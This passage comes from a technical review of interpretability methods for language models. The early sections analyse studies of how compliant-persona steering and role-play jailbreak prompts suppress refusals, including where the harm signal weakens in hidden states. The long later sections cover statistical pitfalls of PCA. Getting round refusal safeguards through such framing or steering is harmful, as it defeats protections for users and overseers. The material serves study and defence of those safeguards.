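| Same, persona direction ablated at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, persona direction ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, persona direction ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, persona direction ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

They conclude that the models still compute refusal under a compliant persona but that the persona prevents its expression in late layers. Their main evidence is the recovery to 96.8% after ablation at layer 20. But this is the layer where they add the persona direction, and they ablate it immediately afterwards. For a unit vector $v$,

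$$(h + \alpha v) - \big(v^\top(h + \alpha v)\big)v = h - (v^\top h)\,v,$$

so $\alpha$ disappears. The ablation simply undoes the steering, and a return to normal refusals is what one would expect whatever the direction represents. Ablation at layer 18 comes before the steering and can't remove it, which explains why it fails. A random direction also leaves the added vector almost untouched.

The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative, and suggest that much of the effect still depends on the added direction two layers later, but less of it does after four. The tests that add the refusal direction back also favour a late effect. The early addition is hard to interpret because the measures disagree. One judge rated 98% of Llama's replies unsafe, while another found almost no harmful information in them.

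Steering also damaged the output. In Llama, 56% of the replies under compliant steering were degenerate, so more than half of the missing refusals did not become usable answers. The main test does not include steering along a random vector of the same length, which can also suppress refusals.

The small negative similarity between the compliant and refusal directions may also matter more than Zhong and Li suggest. They argue that values so far from -1 rule out direct cancellation, but steering by a length $m$ along the compliant direction also moves the hidden state against refusal, by $0.18m$ in Llama and $0.28m$ in Qwen. If $m$ is large, this movement could account for a substantial part of steering's effect. Removing the refusal component from the compliant direction before steering would test this.

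The choice of persona limits what the study shows about role-play in general. "Compliant" is close to the opposite of "refuses", and some of the prompts used to find the direction ask for information without warnings or caveats. A pirate or defence lawyer persona would be a more neutral test.

### Where harm recognition weakens

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured how actual role-play prompts affect hidden states. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, keeping its topic and form, and presented both versions with and without the same role-play text around them. The difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests shows how strongly the model distinguishes the two.

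Chowdhury and colleagues measured this difference with and without role-play, both at the tokens of the request and at the template tokens just before the answer. When role-play had overcome a refusal, the difference at the request kept roughly three quarters or more of its non-role-play strength in late layers, while the difference just before the answer kept about a tenth. When the model still refused, the difference just before the answer kept more than a quarter.

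The model thus appears to detect the harm while reading the request, but this has less influence on the hidden state from which the answer begins. Researchers who measured only the request could conclude that role-play doesn't affect the model's detection of harm. Pan and colleagues measured only the start of the answer, where a weaker harm signal could be mistaken for a "role-play component".

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because, in most of the models, the plain prompts had a system message and the role-play prompts did not. In Gemma, neither set of prompts had one, and the pattern was the same.

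Editing the hidden states just before the answer restored refusals, which supports a causal role for those states. However, some edits that reversed the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests, by about 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, so the directions used in those edits affect refusal broadly.

Chowdhury and colleagues also varied the persona and the scenario separately. The effect of each depended on the rest of the prompt, so there may be no fixed effect of role-play for a single direction to capture. In one follow-up, they tested whether a group of attention heads in Llama distinguishes acting out a scenario from analysing it. Swapping the heads' outputs between two versions of the "analyse" instruction also changed the model's behaviour, so the heads responded to wording and didn't isolate the distinction.

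### Fictional and hypothetical framing

No published study seems to have compared fictional or hypothetical requests with matched real ones while keeping the topic and the model's role the same. Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts used academic, military, historical and security-related scenarios, but did not present them as stories. Son and colleagues included fictional people and things, but asked about them in ordinary questions, and when the subject changed from real to fictional, the model's reply also changed from an answer to a refusal.

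The closest evidence concerns a different property. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how Gemma 3 27B represents whether an answer is factual. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both answers filled in and trained a logistic regression on the hidden states at "Yes" and "No". To measure how well the direction separated right answers from wrong ones, they computed

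$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the regression's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the other one. A negative margin means that, on balance, wrong answers score as more factual.

Such a direction can be fragile. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two wrong answers as examples, the margin became negative. The original direction may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data so that the direction would separate facts from falsehoods in both settings.

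Even this direction reversed during role-play. In one conversation, the model's side of the dialogue claimed spiritual powers and eventually described itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about that subject but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's accuracy in answering questions about the subject also fell, from 78% to zero. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was being played.

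Stories changed the margin for related questions far less than the role-play conversations did. The margin hardly changed when the model's turn contained a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model with the same name becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more when the conversation gives it a role than when the text is openly fictional.

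If that is right, hypothetical framing and role-play should have different effects on hidden states, which would support giving them separate labels. But there were only two stories, and they differed from the role-play conversations in subject as well as form. In the stories, the model described imaginary events, whereas in the conversations it made claims in its own voice. The experiment also measured factuality rather than looking for a direction that represents fiction, and it did not involve refusals.

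Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects on a model's answers at different points in a conversation. This is another reason to test a labelled direction in the setting where a researcher plans to use it. For example, a refusal direction computed from single questions may work differently after a long role-play.

A labelled direction for hypothetical framing would need prompts designed for the purpose. For a set of harmless requests, a researcher could write one version that begins "In my novel, a locksmith explains" and another of the same length that begins "For my course, a locksmith explains". Averaging the differences between the paired hidden states would give

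$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(h_i^{\text{fiction}} - h_i^{\text{real}}\right).$$

The requests are harmless and both versions mention the same character, so neither harm nor the locksmith's role would explain $f$. The wording would need to vary across pairs, because otherwise the direction might represent only the word "novel".

Repeating the procedure with harmful requests would give a second direction, $f_{\text{harm}}$. If fiction affects both kinds of request in the same way, $f_{\text{harm}}$ should be close to $f$. Any extra effect that fiction has on how the model handles harmful requests would appear in $f_{\text{harm}} - f$, which the researcher could compare with the refusal direction. Pan and colleagues' component L14-C2, which they labelled hypothetical framing, could match $f$, $f_{\text{harm}} - f$ or neither.

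## Components produced by noise, near-equal variances and smooth data

A component can match no labelled direction, or partly match several, for purely statistical reasons. PCA returns components for any data, including random numbers. Sampling noise, near-equal variances, the requirement that components be orthogonal, and gradual change along a text can each produce a component that looks meaningful. These causes need different checks, because a component produced by one can pass a test designed for another.

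### Noise

Suppose a set of hidden states is nothing but random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. With unlimited data, every component would have variance $\sigma^2$. In a finite sample, some directions vary more than others by chance, and PCA looks for exactly those directions. In 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far the variances spread when the number of coordinates $d$ and the number of samples $n$ are both large. The largest is close to

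$$\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates this with 1,000 samples of 500 random numbers. Every direction has a true variance of 1, but the variances of the components range from about 0.1 to 2.9. Someone who saw only those variances could conclude that the data had a few important dimensions.

The spread is wider when there are more coordinates than prompts. With 4,096 coordinates and 2,600 prompts, as in Pan and colleagues' data, the first component of pure noise with variance 1 has a variance of about 5.1. (They decomposed a fitted map instead of the hidden states, so the formula does not apply directly to their components.) A new sample of noise would give almost the same value. According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), the largest noise variance fluctuates on a scale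 of $n^{-2/3}$, about 0.005 here before a constant factor.

A variance of 5.1 is only 0.12% of the total of 4,096, so noise of this kind can't explain a first component like Qin and colleagues' social scale, which accounts for 31 to 53% of the variance. It could much more plausibly explain small, later components.

### How noise hides a real direction

Now suppose one direction has some real variance in addition to the noise, and let $\beta$ be the ratio of the real variance to the noise variance. The true variance along this direction is $\sigma^2(1+\beta)$. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, shows that in large samples PCA can detect the direction only if

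$$\beta > \sqrt{d/n}.$$

Below this threshold, the first component has the same variance as in pure noise and is unrelated to the real direction. Above it, the squared cosine similarity between the two is

$$\cos^2 = \frac{1 - d/(n\beta^2)}{1 + d/(n\beta)},$$

and the component's variance is $\sigma^2(1+\beta)\left(1 + d/(n\beta)\right)$, which is always too high. The table applies these formulas to 4,096 coordinates and 2,600 prompts, where the threshold is $\beta = 1.26$ and the noise variance is 1.

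| True variance along the direction | Variance of the first component | Cosine similarity with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 21 | 22.7 | 0.96 |

A direction with three times the variance of the noise is detectable, but the principal component that detects it points 54 degrees away from it, so about 66% of the component's squared length is noise. Steering along this component would push the hidden state mostly in random directions, so a weak effect would not show that the real direction was unimportant.

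Researchers can correct the inflated variance afterwards, but this does not correct the direction. *Optimal Covariance Estimation for Condition Number Loss in the Spiked Model* (2018) points out that each true variance above the threshold corresponds to exactly one inflated value, so researchers can convert an observed 7.9 back to 6.

More prompts help, but Johnstone and Lu (2009) prove in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* that, for a simple model, the first component converges to the real direction only if $d/n$ goes to zero, so the number of prompts must grow faster than the number of coordinates. In samples of realistic size the threshold is less sharp, but Nadler describes a sudden "loss of tracking", in which a small increase in noise gives a noise component more variance than the real one and the first component jumps to a random direction.

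The threshold is high for small samples. Chen and colleagues' study of sycophancy used 200 differences, each with 3,584 coordinates for Qwen-2.5-7B. If the noise were equal in all directions, $\beta$ would have to exceed 4.2, so a direction would need more than five times the variance of the noise. The study kept 100 components, and many of the smaller ones could be mostly noise. This might partly explain why its results changed so much with the number of components.

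### Parallel analysis

Real hidden states don't have equal noise in every direction, so the formula gives only a rough guide. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the formula with a simulation. A common version uses the data themselves:

1. Shuffle each coordinate separately across the prompts. Every coordinate keeps its own values, but the relations between coordinates disappear.
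2. Run PCA on the shuffled data and record the variance of each component.
3. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
4. Keep a real component only if its variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled components with the same rank.

Massive activations can make the test unreliable for later components. In Pythia-160M, the first component holds 92.4% of the variance. Suppose this is because two equally variable coordinates always take extreme values together. Shuffling breaks this link, so the shuffled data have two large components, each with about 46% of the variance. The real second component holds only 0.69%, far less than the second shuffled one, so it fails the test regardless of what it represents. Researchers should remove the outlying tokens or the first component before they test the later components.

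When researchers shuffle the data, they also have to account for how it was collected. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 100 tokens from each of 400 texts are not 40,000 independent samples. Researchers can treat each text as one sample by averaging its hidden states or using the hidden state of a single token, then shuffle across texts.

Randomly swapping the two members of some pairs does not change an uncentred PCA of paired differences, because a difference $x$ and its opposite $-x$ contribute the same amount to $X^\top X$. Shuffling each coordinate separately still works as a noise baseline.

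A component passes parallel analysis if some coordinates vary together more than chance would allow. This is easy in a trained network, where components that reflect vector length, prompt length or topic would all pass. The test can therefore reject a label but gives it little support. Qin and colleagues' permutation test addressed their claim more directly because it shuffled the social levels themselves.

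### Near-equal variances

PCA may not be able to separate two components even when the variance of each is clearly above the noise. If two components have exactly the same variance, so does every direction in the plane they span, and PCA returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair from that plane. If the variances are merely close, the pair it returns depends on chance variation in the sample.

Gerald North and three colleagues, who worked on climate data, proposed a rule of thumb for this in 1982. The sampling error of a component's variance $\lambda$ is about

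$$\delta\lambda \approx \lambda\sqrt{2/n},$$

and a component is unreliable if this error is as large as the gap to its neighbour. Nadler derives the same error for a strong, normally distributed signal with little noise.

Suppose 400 prompts give components that explain 3.0% and 2.9% of the variance. The sampling error of the larger figure is $3.0 \times \sqrt{2/400} \approx 0.21$ percentage points, about twice the gap of 0.1. So 400 prompts are too few to determine which component is larger or where either one points within the plane they span. Reducing the error to the size of the gap would take about 1,800 prompts, and reducing it to half the gap would take about 7,200.

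For normally distributed data, the typical angle by which sampling turns one component towards the other is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/n}}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

radians, as long as the result is small. With variances of 3.0 and 2.0 and 400 prompts, this is 0.12 radians, or 7 degrees. With 3.0 and 2.9, it is 1.5 radians, or 84 degrees. That is far too large for the approximation to hold, and it means that the orientation is essentially arbitrary.

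If the two components came from a study of jailbreaks, a researcher might label one "fiction" and the other "role-play" after reading the prompts that scored highest and lowest on each. Another sample of 400 prompts could instead produce one component for "fictional role-play" and another that contrasts fiction with role-play. Both pairs of labels would fit the same plane, so the first researcher could not claim that the model has one component for each behaviour.

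### Comparing halves of the data

The usual check for stability is to split the prompts into two halves, run PCA on each and compare the results. Comparing components one by one can miss that both halves give the same subspace. Suppose the first half gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the second half gives $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both pairs span the same plane, but every component from one half has an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.71 with every component from the other.

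To compare the planes, let the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the $k$ components from each half. The singular values of $V_A^\top V_B$ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. In this example both are 1, so the subspaces are identical. The mean of the squared singular values is an overlap score, equal to 1 for identical subspaces and about $k/d$ for random ones. If the score is high but the individual components differ between the halves, a researcher should interpret and ablate the plane as a whole.

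Noise lowers the agreement between the two halves of a sample more than it lowers each half's agreement with the real direction. For the direction with a true variance of 6 in the table, the component estimated from 1,300 prompts instead of 2,600 has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the real direction. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so the two estimates have a similarity of only about $0.73^2 \approx 0.54$ with each other. A real direction can therefore produce a value this low, and the component from the full sample would be closer to that direction than the estimate from either half.

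The two halves of the data must be independent. If a collection contains ten rewordings of the same request, all ten belong in the same half. Otherwise, the same topics and templates appear in both halves, and a component that merely tracks them will look stable. Some artefacts, including massive activations, look stable even with a good split because they are properties of the model that appear in every sample.

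Joad and colleagues' labelled refusal directions passed a similar check. Differences of means avoid the mixing problem because they don't depend on ranking variances.

Near-equal variances might also help explain why Gemma's third component hardly matched those of the other models in *The Assistant Axis*. With about 400 role vectors, North's rule gives an error of 7% in each variance, so components whose variances differ by less than that could easily swap places or mix. Gemma's third component may correspond to a combination of the second, third and fourth components in the other models. To test this, one could compare the whole subspaces, using each model's projections for the characters they have in common.

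### Averages over many responses

Averages contain less noise, which changes which checks are useful. If the responses are independent, the noise variance of a role vector is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{character}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of responses in the average. The second term shrinks as $m$ grows. The first, which covers the peculiarities of each character, does not, and only more characters can average it out.

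In Lu and colleagues' data, the number of responses per role vector, $m$, can be anything from 10 to 1,200, so the variance of the response noise may be 120 times larger in one role vector than in another. A poorly measured character could therefore land at the extreme of a component by chance. Repeating the PCA without the role vectors that have few responses would show whether this happened.

Splitting the 240 questions into halves and computing every role vector once from each half tests whether noise in the responses affects the components. Splitting by question is better than splitting by response, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Splitting the characters into halves tests whether the components depend on which characters were chosen. If a character has two role vectors, both should go in the same half. In North's rule, $n$ is the number of characters, not the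 number of responses. Qin and colleagues had thousands of responses but only 75 roles, so the error in each variance is about 16%.

Averages can also create groups that don't exist. Cardini, in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, warns of spurious patterns from between-group PCA, in which a researcher computes components from group averages and then plots the individual members along them. Suppose 30 specimens have 300 random measurements each, with a variance of 1, and a researcher divides them arbitrarily into three groups of ten. Each group average still contains noise with a variance of 0.1 per measurement, so the distance between two averages is about

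$$\sqrt{300 \times (0.1 + 0.1)} \approx 7.7.$$

Each group has a standard deviation of only about 0.95 along the line that joins the averages, so the groups appear to be eight standard deviations apart, although they come from the same distribution.

The same thing can happen if a researcher plots single responses along components computed from those responses. With 4,096 coordinates and equal noise in all of them, two identical characters with ten responses each would appear about 30 standard deviations apart along the line joining their averages. With 1,200 responses each, the gap would still be 2.6 standard deviations. It would be smaller in real hidden states, where most of the noise lies in fewer dimensions. Plotting only responses that did not contribute to the averages avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues' result for the default assistant meets this condition, because they projected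 its responses onto the components afterwards.

### Two features that are not at right angles

More data do not solve the problem that components must be at right angles. Suppose a model has one direction $a$ for role-play and another direction $b$ for fiction, 60 degrees apart. The two features vary independently, with a variance of 1 each. The covariance matrix is then $aa^\top + bb^\top$, and its eigenvectors are the sum $a+b$ and the difference $a-b$, with variances

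$$1 + \cos 60^\circ = 1.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \cos 60^\circ = 0.5.$$

The first component holds 75% of the variance and has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with both features. The second has a similarity of 0.5 with one and $-0.5$ with the other. Neither component matches either feature, even with unlimited data and no noise.

A researcher who compared the first component only with a labelled direction for role-play would find a similarity of 0.87 and might reasonably call the component "role-play". The evidence for calling it "fiction" would look equally good to someone who had only a direction for fiction. It is safer to compare a component with the directions for every behaviour that could plausibly explain it.

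Role-play and fiction often appear in the same prompts, and this makes the mixing worse. If the two features have a correlation of $\rho$ across prompts, the variances of the sum and the difference become

$$(1+\rho)(1+\cos\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\rho)(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the features. With $\rho = 0.6$ and an angle of 60 degrees, the sum holds 92% of the variance. Even if the features are at right angles, it holds 80%. The components are then mixtures solely because of the choice of prompts, even though PCA could in principle have returned both features exactly.

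Unequal variances help principal component analysis recover the feature with the larger variance, but not always the one with the smaller variance. If role-play and fiction are uncorrelated, their directions are 60 degrees apart, and role-play has four times the variance, the first component has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with role-play. The second component has a similarity of only 0.80 with fiction because it must be at right angles to the first.

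Researchers can expose this by collecting equal numbers of four kinds of prompt: role-play in a fictional setting, role-play without fiction, fiction without role-play, and neither. Asking the model to explain a real tax form as a pirate is role-play without much fiction, and asking for a short story told by a narrator is mostly fiction without role-play. This balance makes $\rho$ zero. PCA will still return mixtures if the features are not at right angles, but the difference of means for each feature will recover it because the other feature cancels out.

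Other methods drop the right-angle requirement. One is independent component analysis, mentioned by Dyer and Kording (2023) in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, which looks for features that vary independently instead of directions with large variance. It could find $a$ and $b$ without labels if role-play and fiction occurred independently, but not reliably in a collection of jailbreaks, where they occur together. Dyer and Kording also warn that more flexible methods produce their own artefacts. Their example is jPCA, a method for finding rotations in brain activity, which can find rotations where there are none.

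### Waves in smooth data

In the late 1970s, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began using PCA to summarise how human gene frequencies vary across continents. They drew a map for each component and interpreted the patterns as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) describes these maps as full of gradients and sinusoidal waves. Such shapes arise without any migration if genetic similarity falls with geographic distance. A blog post on the paper, *Sines of expansion* (2008), adds that the migrations may still have happened, but that component maps are a poor way to find out.

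The same can happen with tokens, layers or conversation turns, because neighbours in these sequences also tend to have similar hidden states. Suppose the similarity between positions $t$ and $t+s$ is $c(s)$, which depends only on the distance and is the same in both directions. Away from the ends of the sequence, multiplying the matrix of similarities by a cosine wave gives

$$\sum_s c(s)\cos(\omega(t+s)) = \Big[\sum_s c(s)\cos(\omega s)\Big]\cos(\omega t).$$

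The sine terms cancel because $c(s) = c(-s)$, leaving the same wave multiplied by the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector of the matrix. When $c(s)$ falls gradually, this number is largest for slow waves, so they become the first components. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a regular grid.

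The four points $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ show the effect. Each step from one point to the next goes in a new direction, and no step reverses an earlier one. Their positions along the first two components, up to sign, are as follows.

| Component | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.35 | -0.35 | -0.85 | 68% |
| Second | 0.35 | -0.35 | -0.35 | 0.35 | 20% |

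The first component changes steadily from beginning to end. The second falls, then rises back to exactly its starting value. If these were four turns of a conversation, someone could interpret the second component as showing that the model left its usual persona and then returned to it, even though the fourth point is the farthest from the first.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that long random walks behave in this way when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The share of the variance held by component $k$ approaches

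$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The position along component $k$ at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. A plot of the second component against the first is therefore a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. So did much of the path that the parameters of an image-recognition network followed during training, although its first component was larger than in a random walk.

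Each layer of a language model adds an update to the previous hidden state. If these updates were equally long and unrelated in direction, a PCA over the layers of a single token would give a first component that had about 61% of the variance and changed steadily from early to late layers, and a second that reversed direction at the middle layers. Real updates differ in length and are somewhat related in direction, so they would match this pattern only roughly. Still, a curve that bends at the middle layers would be weak evidence that the model switches to a different kind of processing there.

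The waves weaken if something keeps pulling the state back to a fixed point. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model this as

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)x_{t-1} + \text{noise},$$

and find that the process stops behaving like a random walk after about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is only five steps. With $\alpha = 1$, the states are independent and there is no systematic wave. A conversation in which each reply depends mostly on the latest message should therefore show weaker waves than one that builds on everything said so far, unless the messages themselves change gradually.

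Differences in timing can produce wave-like components too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains this for neurons recorded in separate sessions, whose responses start at slightly different times. For a language model, suppose a researcher measures the projection onto the refusal direction at each token of many replies. In every reply it follows the same bell-shaped curve $z(t)$, but with a small shift $\tau_i$:

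$$z(t+\tau_i) \approx z(t) + \tau_i z'(t).$$

If the shifts average to zero, centring removes $z(t)$ and leaves $\tau_i z'(t)$. The first component is then the derivative of the curve, which is positive before the peak and negative after it. This component could look like two opposing stages of refusal, although the replies differ only in when the refusal begins. Aligning the replies at the start of the refusal before running PCA would remove it.

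### How to recognise a false wave

Parallel analysis does not filter out these waves, because shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the smoothness, so the real first component explains much more variance than the shuffled ones. Splitting a text into odd and even tokens does not help either, since both halves contain the same gradual change. Shuffling whole tokens leaves the components unchanged, because PCA ignores row order.

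Comparing separate conversations works better. Two unrelated random walks give almost the same curves when plotted, but their principal directions are nearly at right angles to each other. A researcher should therefore compare the directions, or compute the component from one conversation and measure how much variance it explains in another. Even a direction that explains variance in both conversations may represent only the position in the text.

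Another check is to repeat the PCA on part of the sequence. In a random walk, the second component reverses direction in the middle of whichever part the researcher analyzes. If the user asks at turn 6 for the model to play a pirate, any real effect of that request should stay at turn 6 when the analysis leaves out the last few turns.

A third option is to build a comparison sequence from the real one by randomly reversing the sign of each step and adding the steps up again. When the steps are nearly at right angles to each other, this hardly changes the distances between points, so the waves remain. A real return to an earlier state disappears because it depends on later steps cancelling earlier ones. In biology, *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) instead presents a version of PCA that explicitly models the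 similarity between neighbours and removes its effect.

Studies that project a conversation onto a direction computed from other data largely avoid the problem. Lu and colleagues measured persona drift this way, using an Assistant Axis computed from separate responses. A PCA of the drifting conversations themselves would need these checks.

### When a wave is real

A wave-shaped component can also reflect something the network uses. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue this for networks trained to predict the properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds a nucleus together. The network converts the numbers of protons and neutrons into vectors, which form a helix along the first three principal components, with the numbers roughly in order. False waves could appear in such data because neighbouring nuclei have similar properties. Kitouni and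 colleagues respond directly to the main statement of that danger for neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023).

One of their arguments is that a few components are enough for good predictions. They kept the first $k$ components at a given layer, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network. With a relatively small $k$, the error was close to that of the full network. This shows that these components contain most of the information the network needs, but false waves could give the same result. The first 66 components of a long random walk hold about 99% of its variance, so keeping them would preserve most of what a network could read from the walk. The argument may also apply poorly to language models, since *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* found that they seem to need most of their full width.

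Their argument from the shape of the components is stronger. In Shinn's phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. The first two components of the proton vectors separate even numbers from odd ones. Alternating at every step is the fastest possible wave, so smoothness alone would put this pattern among the smallest components. The even-odd pattern also has a physical basis, because protons and neutrons form pairs, and the standard formula for nuclear energy includes a term for this pairing.

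Kitouni and colleagues also found that stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, much like the nuclear-volume term in the standard formula. Increasing its radius sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions, an effect they tentatively connect with the term for an imbalance between protons and neutrons. These changes are the counterpart of steering in a language model. They are better evidence than the retained accuracy because each had its own effect on the output.
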